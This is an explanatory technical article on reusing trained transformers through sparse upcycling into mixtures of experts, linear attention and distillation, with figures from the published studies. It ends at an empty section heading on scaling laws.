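# Converting trained transformers into new architectures by upcycling and distillation

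## What can be reused from a trained transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Training one from scratch means starting with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and correcting them over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This takes a lot of computation. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 314 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 arithmetic operations) and that of Google's PaLM, two years later, at 2,527.

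A developer who wants a different architecture would normally pay for training again, because a new design starts from random weights. Conversion reduces this cost by turning a trained model into a model of another architecture while reusing its weights or outputs. Some developers convert models to process long documents with less computation, others to add capacity without adding much computation per token. What they can reuse depends on which part of the network they change.

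### The parts of a transformer

An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that share one form but have different weights. Each block contains a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a channel mixer, which works on each position separately. In a standard transformer the sequence mixer is attention and the channel mixer is a small feed-forward network, usually with two layers. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, point out that attention is the only part that acts across positions. In the arrangement most current models use, a block computes

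h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

where Norm rescales the vectors to keep their size steady, and the added x or h means that each layer only contributes a correction to what came in. After the last block, an output head turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) makes these scores into probabilities.

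Attention itself works by lookup. The layer multiplies the vector at each position t by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. It then compares the current query with the keys of all tokens so far and averages their values accordingly:

o_t = Σ_i a_(t,i) v_i, with a_(t,i) = exp(k_i · q_t / √d) / Σ_j exp(k_j · q_t / √d)

Both sums run over positions 1 to t, and d is the dimension of each key. Each layer of a real model runs many such lookups, called heads, in parallel and combines their results.

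When a transformer writes text one token at a time, the weight on each old token depends on the new query, which did not exist when the model first read that token. No summary made in advance will give the exact answer, so the model has to store every key and value in the KV cache. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache's size as 2·B·T·L·H·d·s bytes, which covers two vectors (a key and a value) for B texts of T tokens each, in L layers with H stored heads of dimension d, at s bytes per number. With one text, 32 layers, 32 heads, d = 128 and two bytes per number, each token adds about half a megabyte, and a 100,000-token document fills about 52 gigabytes. Sharing keys and values between heads shrinks the cache, but its size still grows linearly with T. Reading the document also takes a number of comparisons that grows with the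 square of its length.

### Dropping the softmax

Katharopoulos and colleagues got rid of the growing cache by replacing the exponential with a similarity that factors into a part for the key and a part for the query. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, give the simplest version, which drops the exponential and the denominator altogether. What remains is a sum of values weighted by plain dot products, and since matrix multiplication is associative, the query can come out of the sum:

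o_t = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t) = (Σ_i v_i k_i^T) q_t = S_t q_t

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

In linear attention, each new token adds one d × d matrix to a running total S_t, and the model can then discard the token. In the example above, S_t holds 128 × 128 numbers per head at any sequence length, as many as the cached keys and values of 64 tokens.

The drawback is interference between stored items. Suppose the state holds two key-value pairs, with keys of length one, and the model uses k_1 as its query to retrieve v_1. It gets back v_1 + v_2 (k_2 · k_1). The second term disappears only if the two keys are orthogonal, and a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Stored items therefore begin to interfere once the text is longer than d tokens, a point Yang and colleagues take from earlier work by Schlag and colleagues. The purely additive update also cannot remove items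 that are no longer needed, though later gated versions let old contents decay. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported performance similar to softmax attention on image generation and speech recognition, but according to Yang and colleagues, the early variants generally did worse on language.

A recurrent state of fixed size cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exponential of a dot product expands into an infinite series of polynomial terms, so softmax attention written as a recurrence needs a state of infinite dimension. A conversion that replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size state therefore starts with an approximation error to repair.

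### State-space models and mixtures of experts

A state-space model (SSM) is another sequence mixer with a fixed-size state. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, define its basic form by two equations,

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t + D x_t

where h_t is the state, x_t the input, y_t the output and the four matrices are learned. To generate the next token the layer needs the current state and nothing else from the past. In Mamba, the best-known SSM, the matrices themselves vary with the input, so that the layer can choose what to retain.

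Fu and colleagues also tested what a model loses by using a fixed state. They gave two-layer models a short string of key-value pairs and asked for the value belonging to one key. Attention scored 100, two earlier SSM designs scored 86 and 78, and guessing would have scored 25. Their own redesigned layer, H3, reached 99.8, so the weakness came partly from the earlier designs. However, the strings were only about 20 tokens long, so these results are weak evidence of recall over a long document. In a more realistic test with 12-layer language models, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, close to the transformer's 20.6 (lower is better), and a hybrid that kept attention in two layers did better than both, at 19.6.

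Mixing has since become normal practice. Of the eleven high-performing open-weight models that Tan and colleagues list as of September 2026, five use linear attention in most of their layers, and all eleven keep some layers that can look up individual past tokens. Tan and colleagues note that we can't conclude from this list that the attention design is what makes these models good, since they also differ in size and training.

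A mixture of experts (MoE) changes the channel mixer instead, replacing the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. In the common top-K scheme, the token goes to the K experts with the highest scores, often one or two, and the layer sums their outputs weighted by those scores. The parameter count can grow many times over while the computation per token changes little. Ten of the eleven models on Tan and colleagues' list work this way. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

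### Reusing weights

A new model can reuse a trained matrix wherever it needs one with the same shape and a similar role. Linear attention uses W_Q, W_K and W_V, as softmax attention does, so it can start from the trained matrices even though it computes something different with them. An MoE can initialise every expert with the trained feed-forward network. The embeddings, normalisation layers and output head are usually copied unchanged, and further training then adapts the whole model.

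Reusing a trained model's weights also carries over its design choices. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an openly released mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, calls this a large disadvantage of building an MoE from a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Developers can still add new components, but they can't change how the original model was initialised.

The best case is a function-preserving start, in which the new model computes exactly what the old one did before any further training. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, built the early example, for image classifiers rather than language models. If the old network, or teacher, computes f(x; θ), they look for parameters θ' of the new network g such that

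f(x; θ) = g(x; θ') for every input x.

Net2Net introduced two operations that enlarge a trained network without changing its output. The first makes a layer wider by duplicating a unit. The copy gets the same incoming weights, so it produces the same activation, and each of the two units gets half of the original outgoing weight, so the next layer receives the same total. Adding a little noise then keeps the two units from learning the same thing. The second makes the network deeper by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works for rectified linear units, because applying them twice gives the same result as applying them once, but not for the logistic sigmoid.

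Chen and colleagues trained a narrow network on the ImageNet image collection, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to standard size. The widened network reached roughly its final validation accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while an identical network trained from random weights needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Starting from the narrow network therefore shortened the wider network's training without changing its final accuracy, at least when the type of layer stayed the same.

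They first tried a more general method, in which they started a student network from random weights and trained its hidden layers to predict the teacher's. In principle, this would have allowed any architecture to learn from any other. It gave no compelling speed-up over ordinary training, so they turned to methods that were, in their words, "limited in scope but more effective". A recurring question in the rest of the subject is how far a new architecture can differ from the old one before the benefit of starting from a trained model disappears.

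An MoE whose experts are all copies of the old network can start out computing the same function as that network if every token reaches an expert and the router's weights add up to one. Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw an initial drop in quality because their routing did not guarantee this. A model that replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size state can't start out computing the same function, for the reason Sieber and colleagues give.

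### Reusing outputs

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a model's form could change while its knowledge stayed the same. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A second network of any architecture can then learn the mapping by imitating the first, a process they called distillation.

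For a language model the teacher supplies, at each position in a text, a probability for every possible next token. Write c_t for the text up to position t, p_T for the teacher's probabilities and p_S for the student's. The usual loss is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

L = Σ_t Σ_w p_T(w | c_t) · log [ p_T(w | c_t) / p_S(w | c_t) ]

with w running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. Because the teacher's probability multiplies each term, the student pays heavily for ruling out a token that the teacher finds plausible, and rather little for giving some probability to tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. (The reverse KL swaps the two distributions and the emphasis with them.) The loss differs from the cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues minimised only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't affect.

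Two refinements to distillation are common. The first divides all logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distributions and raises the small probabilities. The second adds the ordinary loss on the correct answers. *KDExplainer* (2021), a study of how distillation works, defines the combined loss as α times the label loss plus (1 − α) times the KL term. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the label loss than on the KL term.

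"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors and a smaller one (the student), trained normally, made 146. The student made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. In a further test, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after its score for that class was corrected by hand. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on other digits. Both were feed-forward networks of the same type, so the experiment shows how much information the outputs carry but doesn't test a change of architecture.

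Distillation on outputs can be used even when the teacher's and student's weights have different shapes. The two models need a shared vocabulary if their probabilities are compared token by token, and the teacher has to run on all the training text.

### Three comparisons and the sunk cost

A converted model may score better than the original only because it has seen more data, so it should first be compared with the original model trained further on the same extra budget. Komatsuzaki and colleagues made this comparison for an image model that they converted into an MoE. Gaining one point on an ImageNet test took 58% more training time if they kept the old architecture and 13% more if they converted the model.

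The second comparison is with the new architecture trained from scratch, which shows what it can do without inherited weights or constraints. This training takes a lot of compute, and researchers often skip it. Chen and colleagues set an ImageNet record of 78.5% with an enlarged network but lacked the resources to train that network from random weights, so their result doesn't show whether the conversion helped or hurt its final accuracy.

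The third is the teacher's score on each ability that matters, not just the average score. A model with attention that uses less compute may match its teacher on general text but fail to find a name mentioned 50,000 tokens earlier.

All three depend on which training compute is counted. Komatsuzaki and colleagues treat the compute used to train the original checkpoint (the saved weights they start from) as "sunk", and their charts count only the training after it. Counted this way, an MoE language model trained from scratch catches up with the converted one at about 120% of the original model's training compute. By then the converted model has used about 220% in total, including the original run. Converting is therefore the better choice for someone who already has the checkpoint and has less than about 120% of its training compute available, but someone who would have to train the checkpoint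 first would do better to train the MoE directly.

Token counts can also leave out the original model's training. The conversion experiment in *OLMoE* took a dense model already trained on 2 trillion tokens and trained it for 610 billion more as an MoE. Counting only the 610 billion understates the total by a factor of more than four. Similarly, the training budget reported for a distilled student rarely includes the teacher's training.

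It is fair to leave out the compute used to train the old model when that model exists anyway, for instance because its developer has published the weights. Leaving it out is misleading when the claim is about how much compute a capability requires, or about what a developer without a strong model of its own could do.

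## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Replacing the feed-forward layers is the least disruptive kind of conversion, because attention and the KV cache stay the same and the new model can compute almost the same function as the old one on its first training step. The basic procedure, sparse upcycling, dates from 2022, and later recipes mostly change one or two of its steps.

### The 2022 procedure

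Komatsuzaki and colleagues took a trained dense model and built a new one with the same number and shape of blocks. They copied the embeddings, the attention and normalisation layers, the output head and half of the feed-forward layers unchanged. Each remaining feed-forward layer became an MoE layer with 32 experts, all exact copies of the original layer. In language models they converted every second layer. In a 12-block vision model, converting the last five or six blocks worked best, and converting the first block tended to cause problems.

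The router is the only part with no counterpart in the dense model. It is usually a single matrix, and here it started from small random numbers. Training then continued with the same batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule as the original run.

Top-K routing can send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. Komatsuzaki and colleagues preferred expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects its tokens. For n tokens and E experts, the layer computes an n × E table of probabilities and gives each expert the C·n/E tokens that score highest for it, where C is the capacity factor. At C = 1 the experts together process n tokens, as many as the dense layer did, so the computation hardly changes. The researchers usually set C to 2, which gave the best quality for the compute.

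Expert choice routing gives every expert an equal load, but some tokens go to several experts and some to none. It also needs all the tokens at once, because whether an expert takes a token depends on the other tokens, and a model that is writing text has only the tokens so far. In their language experiments on Google's T5, Komatsuzaki and colleagues therefore used expert choice in the encoder, which reads the input, and top-2 routing in the decoder, which writes the output.

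The initial drop in quality comes partly from router weights that don't add up to one. If three identical experts process a token with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the layer produces only 0.6 of the dense layer's output. Dividing the weights by their sum fixes this, and it helped the vision models. In the language models it slightly lowered the later score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 79.3 to 78.8, so they don't use it. The initial drop was larger with more experts, but further training made up for it.

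A developer can copy the optimiser's state from the dense run along with the weights. This state includes running statistics of each weight's past gradients, which the optimiser uses to set the size of the next step. Copying it helped the vision models but made no difference to the language models.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, grew from 100 million to 978 million parameters in the conversion. On ImageNet, with ten labelled examples per class, the original scored 72.2%. The converted model reached 73.2% with 13% extra training, and the dense model reached 73.3% with 58% extra. T5-Base grew from 248 million parameters to 2 billion. The original scored 77.2 on SuperGLUE. After 60% more training the dense model scored 77.1, and the converted model scored 79.2 after the same extra time. The gain was smaller for T5-Large, where the dense model reached 85.7 and the converted one 86.0 on about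 60% more training. Scores after fine-tuning varied a good deal, so a gap of 0.3 points means little.

These results are dated. The largest dense model in the study had 2.85 billion parameters, and the conditions were favourable because the converted models trained on the same data as the originals, with a learning-rate schedule that continued without a jump. Doubov, Sardana and Chiley (2024), in *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning*, point out that people who convert open models today usually don't have the original data and start from a learning rate that has already decayed to its minimum. The 13% figure shows that the method can work, but it is a poor guide to how much extra training a current language model would need.

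### Counting the parameters

Take a dense model with 7 billion parameters and vectors of dimension d. Suppose that each block has four d × d matrices for attention (query, key, value and output) and three d × 4d matrices in its feed-forward layer. Now replace every feed-forward layer with eight copies, two of them active for each token. Per block this gives

dense: 4d² + 12d² = 16d²

MoE, stored: 4d² + 8 · 12d² = 100d²

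MoE, active per token: 4d² + 2 · 12d² = 28d²

The stored model has about 44 billion parameters, 100/16 times as many as the original, so its weights take more than six times the memory. About 12 billion parameters are active for each token, 28/16 times as many as in the original, so the computation per token grows by a factor of 1.75. These counts ignore the embeddings and the router, which adds only 8d numbers per block. The computation stays at the dense model's level only if a single expert is active.

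Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released around the start of 2024, has nearly this shape. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) states that the model uses two experts and 13 billion active parameters per token, and reports better results than Llama 2 70B, a dense model with more than five times as many active parameters. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Both parameter counts are slightly higher than in the example because feed-forward layers make up a larger share of Mixtral. The layer sizes in Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, imply that one set of experts has 5.6 billion parameters, so eight sets account for 45 of the 47 billion.

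### Whether Mixtral came from Mistral 7B

Mixtral has the same number of layers and the same dimensions as Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model, so many people have concluded that Mistral AI made Mixtral by upcycling it. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, count Mixtral among upcycled models but note that its makers gave no details. They offer no evidence of their own, and their list also includes DeepSeek, although Lo and colleagues describe DeepSeek's MoE as trained from scratch.

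The weights give better evidence that Mixtral's experts began as copies of Mistral 7B's feed-forward layers. Lo and colleagues compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.6. Between one Mixtral expert and another it was mostly 0.2 to 0.4, and among the experts of DeepSeekMoE and of xAI's Grok-1, both trained from scratch, it was close to zero. Networks that start from different random weights may learn similar neurons in a different order, so Lo and colleagues also looked for the reordering of neurons that would make two experts most alike. Reordering raised the similarity of Mixtral's experts by only about 0.001, because their neurons were already lined up, as they would be in copies.

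The similarity figures are also consistent with each other. If each expert had drifted from the Mistral layer in its own independent direction, two experts that each have a similarity of 0.6 to that layer should have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to each other, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues found. When He and colleagues upcycled a model of their own at a high learning rate, its experts ended up 0.6 to 0.7 similar to the original layers. Mixtral's experts therefore very probably descend from Mistral 7B or from an earlier checkpoint that both models share. The weights don't show which, and Lo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Mistral AI had not revealed its training method.

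Lo and colleagues found that Mixtral's experts become less alike in deeper layers, except in the last one. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) reports nearly the reverse for the instruction-tuned version, with the most distinct experts in the first layer. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to merge or remove experts, but much less to the question of ancestry.

### Why identical experts specialise slowly

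An MoE is worth its extra memory only if its experts come to do different things. Exact copies are a bad start for this, and the reason is visible in the layer's formula. With top-K routing and weights p_i that add up to one, the output is

y = Σ_i p_i E_i(x), summed over the K selected experts.

If every E_i is the same function F, then y = F(x) whatever the weights are. The router therefore has no effect on the output, and the prediction loss initially does not favor any expert over another. The experts begin to differ only because a random router sends them different tokens, and the differences start out small.

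In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) upcycled a 1.5-billion-parameter model into eight experts by plain copying and, after long training, checked which experts processed Japanese, English and code. In every layer, two experts processed nearly all the tokens. Developers normally add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. Applying it layer by layer spread the tokens out but barely changed the training loss or the test scores. Evidently, experts can be used evenly without specialising. In a model that the team trained from scratch, the three kinds of text went to different experts.

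The learning rate also matters, and by the end of a dense model's training it has usually fallen to a small fraction of its peak. When He et al. upcycled a 2-billion-parameter model and continued training at that final low rate, the experts stayed almost identical to the original layer, with a similarity close to 1. The loss started lower than in the other runs but soon levelled off. When they raised the rate to between half and all of its original peak and let it decay again, the loss was higher at first but lower in the end.

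### Recipes that break the symmetry

To make the copied experts differ, Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried adding random noise to each one, but small amounts had almost no effect and large amounts hurt performance. Three later methods differentiate the experts in other ways.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) makes the experts different before combining them. The researchers trained three copies of Llama 2 7B separately, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward layers of these three models and the original as four experts, averaged all the other weights, and trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens so that the router could learn to use the experts. Because the copies don't need to communicate while they train separately, the same hardware can process more data.

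Averaged over twelve tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning, Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9. With the same data, plain upcycling scored 46.3 and the dense model 44.5. With roughly equal compute, plain upcycling reached 47.3 on less than half as many tokens as Branch-Train-MiX, so most of the advantage seems to come from processing more tokens for the same compute. The experts do specialise, since freezing them in the final stage barely hurt performance, but this may be the wrong kind of specialisation. Text samples in *Mixtral of Experts* suggest that in ordinary MoE training the choice of expert depends more on syntax than on domain. In Nakamura and colleagues' longer runs, Branch-Train-MiX started ahead of plain upcycling and then improved no faster.

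He and colleagues at NVIDIA left the copies identical and relied on the higher learning rate to separate them. Much of their recipe deals with another problem, which is that newer MoE models use many small experts rather than a few large ones, and a small expert can't hold a copy of a whole feed-forward layer. Cutting the layer into, say, eight slices and copying each slice eight times gives 64 experts with eight active. But the dense layer's output is the sum of all eight slices, so the router has to pick exactly one copy of each to reproduce it. Random choices would do that about 0.4% of the time. When He and colleagues tried this naive version, the loss was very high and never came back down to the original level.

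Virtual groups ensure that the new layer initially computes each slice of the dense layer once. In the smallest case, there are two slices, A and B, with two copies of each. The router starts with one set of weights shared by A1 and B1 and another shared by A2 and B2. It therefore gives A1 and B1 equal scores for any token, and does the same for A2 and B2, so the top two experts are one matching pair.

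The second repair corrects the scale of the layer's output, which is 64 times too small because a softmax over 64 nearly equal scores gives each expert a weight of about 1/64. To compensate, He and colleagues multiply both weight matrices of each expert by the cube root of 64, which is 4. The cube root is right for their 15-billion-parameter model because its activation function squares the result of the first matrix, so a factor applied to both matrices multiplies the output three times. The same scaling improved the training loss by 1.5% even with eight full-size experts, one of them active.

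The large test started from Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. The team trained it for another trillion tokens in three forms:

| Model | Validation loss | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense, trained further | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| 64 small experts, 8 active | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| 8 full-size experts, 2 active | 1.306 | 67.6 |

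The paper's abstract compares 67.6 with 65.3, but the model with two full-size experts does more computation per token than the dense one. The version with 64 small experts does the same amount as the dense model and scores 0.9 points higher. Further training alone added 6 points, so in this test the extra data helped much more than the new architecture. NVIDIA has since added both virtual groups and weight scaling to its training library, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes.

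Drop-Upcycling is designed to break the symmetry between experts. Nakamura and colleagues copy the feed-forward layer into every expert, then replace the weights of an independently chosen random half of each expert's neurons with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. They replace whole neurons, meaning the matching rows and columns in all three matrices, so the remaining neurons still work. Any two experts share about a quarter of the original neurons. The new model therefore starts further from the dense model than an upcycled model needs to.

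The comparison of the recipes used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained on a trillion tokens and averaged 32.5 on twelve Japanese and English tasks.

| Start of the eight experts | Further tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 500 billion | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 500 billion | 39.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 800 billion | 38.6 |
| Half of the neurons replaced | 500 billion | 40.3 |
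| All of the neurons replaced | 500 billion | 38.9 |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row, which kept only the trained attention and embeddings and discarded the feed-forward weights, did better than the one that copied those weights exactly. At least on this budget, the harm from the symmetry between the copies outweighed the benefit of the knowledge in them. Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found that randomly initialised experts lagged behind copies for a long time before catching up, so the ranking depends on how long training continues.

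At a larger scale, Nakamura and colleagues turned a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters into an MoE with 5.9 billion active parameters and 18 billion in total. It scored 44.4, against 44.5 for a dense model with 13 billion parameters. They put its training compute at 27% of the larger dense model's, but this excludes the compute used to train the original 3.7-billion-parameter model. Including that raises the share to 63%.

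He and colleagues had tested two techniques from the Qwen team at Alibaba, replacing half of the expert weights at random and shuffling the weights, and found no improvement. Their runs used a 2-billion-parameter model, about 110 billion tokens and the raised learning rate, which may already have provided part of the benefit. Nakamura and colleagues saw an advantage from replacement within 150 billion tokens, so the shorter run is at best part of the explanation. Nobody seems to have compared the two recipes directly at full scale.

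More recent work mostly looks for a gentler way to make the copies differ. *SPRI* (2026) argues that random changes can damage what the dense model knew, especially when developers can't train the model for long afterward. It derives the differences between experts from the trained weights by splitting up their singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simpler parts. *Router Upcycling* (2025) instead replaces the single randomly initialized router with a mixture of routers.

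### The cost of running the converted model

Upcycling takes little training compute but makes the model slower to serve. Doubov, Sardana and Chiley at Databricks measured the slowdown on NVIDIA H100 chips. They converted dense models of 436 million and 1.4 billion parameters into mixtures of eight experts and compared them with the same dense models trained further using the same number of operations. The upcycled models usually reached a lower loss, but they were clearly ahead on test questions only after extra training equal to 20 to 40% of the original budget. The improvement on those questions reached about 20% for the smaller model and stayed under 15% for the larger.

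They also timed an 8-billion-parameter model and a 47-billion-parameter MoE of the kind one would get by upcycling it. This pair shows the problem at a realistic size:

| Dense model | Converted model | Loss of throughput, one active expert | Loss of throughput, two active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 436M | 1.6B | 37% | 44% |
| 1.4B | 6.7B | 34% | 38% |
| 8B | 47B | 36% | 44% |

With two active experts, a slowdown is expected because each token needs more arithmetic. With one active expert, the arithmetic is about the same as in the dense model, but throughput still falls by a third. Doubov and colleagues suggest that the larger weights take up memory the server could otherwise use to process more requests at once. In the worked example above, the weights grow from 14 to about 88 gigabytes at two bytes per number. They also suspect that the serving software, vLLM, was less well optimised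 for MoE models, so some of the gap may have closed since 2024. Small experts add overhead because the hardware has to sort tokens between them and multiply smaller matrices, so He and colleagues kept a version with full-size experts.

The original dense model is the right comparison for someone who chose a small model because it takes little compute to run. Someone who wants a certain quality would instead compare the MoE with a larger dense model, which Doubov and colleagues didn't time. Mixtral's result against Llama 2 70B suggests that an MoE can be much more efficient than a larger dense model of similar quality, at least in arithmetic per token.

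Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MASKerade*, try to eliminate the extra memory that an MoE needs. They freeze the trained feed-forward layer and define each expert as a mask that switches off some of the layer's weights, so all the experts share one set of weights. Their main design has four experts, each keeping two of every four weights. Each token uses two experts, which nominally takes the same arithmetic as one dense pass. The model gains no new weights apart from the router, so it gives up much of the extra capacity that makes an MoE attractive.

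### Models that developers have released

Developers have reported using upcycling for three MoE models released in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team made the MoE version of Qwen2 with the method that He and colleagues tested, in which weights are shuffled and partly replaced. Nakamura and colleagues think this method may be close to their own, but found the Qwen report too brief to be sure. Skywork built Skywork-MoE from its dense 13-billion-parameter model, and MiniCPM's developers built MiniCPM-MoE from one of their small dense models. Nakamura and colleagues have also published the weights of their models, including the MoE with 18 billion parameters.

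The clearest recent case is Marco-MoE, a family of multilingual models from Alibaba's international commerce arm that combines most of the ideas above. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small dense model. They cut its feed-forward layers into slices, scaled the weights up by a cube root as He and colleagues do, applied Drop-Upcycling and set the router's weights to zero. The smaller model has 232 experts per layer, eight of them active, and uses 0.6 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token, about as many as the dense original. The larger one uses 0.86 billion of its 17.3 billion.

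In a trial run of 100 billion tokens, the loss fell much faster with upcycling than without it. The full training run used 5.1 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. In the developers' own tests, the instruction-tuned versions match or beat models with 3 to 14 times as many active parameters. But those versions were also post-trained on example answers and distilled from higher-capacity teacher models, and the multilingual training data, much of it synthetic, improved a dense model's scores in separate tests. The benchmark results therefore don't show how much the conversion contributed.

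## When upcycling beats training a mixture of experts from scratch

A developer with a dense model can upcycle it into a mixture of experts (MoE) or train an MoE from random weights. The upcycled model starts far ahead, but the model trained from scratch gains more from each further token and eventually catches up. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that catching up took about 120% of the compute already spent on the dense model, while two years later the *OLMoE* team found that it took about 25%.

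### Two measurements of the crossover

The 120% figure comes from T5-Base. Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained an upcycled MoE and a randomly initialised one, and plotted the quality of both against extra training time, as a percentage of the dense model's original training time. They attribute the randomly initialised model's faster progress per step to its higher learning rate and to experts that could develop independently from the beginning. They found upcycling most effective when the extra training budget was between 10% and 60% of the original. With a very small extra budget, the upcycled model and the dense model trained further both stayed close to the original checkpoint, so they performed similarly.

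The *OLMoE* team at the Allen Institute for AI converted OLMo-1B, a dense model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into an MoE with eight experts, two of them active per token. They trained it on 610 billion more tokens, alongside an MoE with the same settings that started from random weights. The upcycled model led early on, but the model trained from scratch caught up at about 500 billion tokens and moved ahead at about 600 billion, just before the runs ended.

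The 25% and 120% figures differ partly because the two teams measured different things. The 25% is a share of tokens (500 billion out of 2 trillion), while Komatsuzaki and colleagues measured training time. An MoE with two active experts does about 1.75 times as much arithmetic per token as its dense original, so 500 billion MoE tokens take about as much arithmetic as 875 billion dense ones. That is about 44% of the dense run, still well under half of 120%.

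*OLMoE* also illustrates the older result with an example that doesn't fit it. An MoE trained from scratch needs 2.4 trillion tokens to match a model trained on 2 trillion tokens as a dense model and only 0.4 trillion after upcycling. But in the chart by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, both models get the same amount of extra training, so when they meet, the upcycled model has also used 120% of the dense budget in extra training. Upcycling therefore saves much less than the example suggests.

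The remaining difference has several possible causes. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used expert choice routing in the encoder, whereas *OLMoE* has no encoder and lets each token choose its experts. OLMo-1B had also been trained on far more data than is efficient for a model of its size. The *OLMoE* team suspect that OLMo-1B's weights were already close to the best values for a dense model, which would limit how much further training could change the copied experts.

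### Inherited hyperparameters

*OLMoE*'s main criticism of upcycling is that the new model inherits hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, from the old one. OLMo-1B lacked QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys so that attention scores can't grow too large. Its weights were initialised from a normal distribution that wasn't truncated to remove extreme values. Both choices made training less stable in separate tests, and one model with this initialisation began to diverge at around 450 billion tokens. After upcycling, a developer could add QK-Norm but couldn't change the initialisation.

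This is a good reason to start afresh, but it doesn't explain why the crossover came so early. The MoE trained from scratch in that comparison used the same settings, including both flaws. A new model with better settings would presumably have caught up even sooner. The crossover point is also less certain because the two models met at about the length of training where the ordinary initialisation had become unstable in the other test. The team planned to train their own MoE on 5 trillion tokens, 2.5 times the dense model's token budget, and at that length they would have preferred random weights on either estimate.

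### Skywork's rule of thumb

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-MoE*, ran a smaller experiment with more starting points. They trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and kept checkpoints at 100 billion and 300 billion. From each checkpoint, and from random weights, they trained MoEs with eight experts on budgets of 100 billion and 300 billion tokens. They estimate that training an MoE takes about twice as many GPU hours per token as training a dense model, including communication between chips. If the full dense run takes C GPU hours, the two MoE budgets take about ⅔C and 2C.

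On the larger budget, the MoE trained from scratch beat every upcycled model, including one whose learning rate the team had raised to improve it. The from-scratch model's experts had a similarity of zero throughout. The upcycled models' experts became less similar over time, and the model whose experts stayed most similar performed worst.

Wei and colleagues recommend upcycling when the MoE's training budget is far below what the dense model cost to train, and training from scratch when it is at least twice that cost. They also recommend training from scratch when there is no dense checkpoint, since there is no earlier training cost to recover.

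The upper half of the rule has better support than the lower half. On the smaller budget, the model trained from scratch did about as well as the one upcycled from the 100-billion-token checkpoint. However, that checkpoint had taken only a third of C to train, so this tie also came at twice the dense model's training compute. The model upcycled from the 300-billion-token checkpoint did worse than both, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to its constant learning rate, which was a tenth of the dense model's peak. The experiment therefore didn't test a well-tuned continuation of the fully trained model on a small budget. The rule also doesn't cover budgets between "far below" and twice the dense model's training compute, a range that includes both earlier crossovers, at 44% and 120%.

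The Skywork team followed their own rule with Skywork-MoE, which has 146 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. They upcycled their existing dense model and trained the result on a condensed subset of their corpus.

### A scaling law for upcycled models

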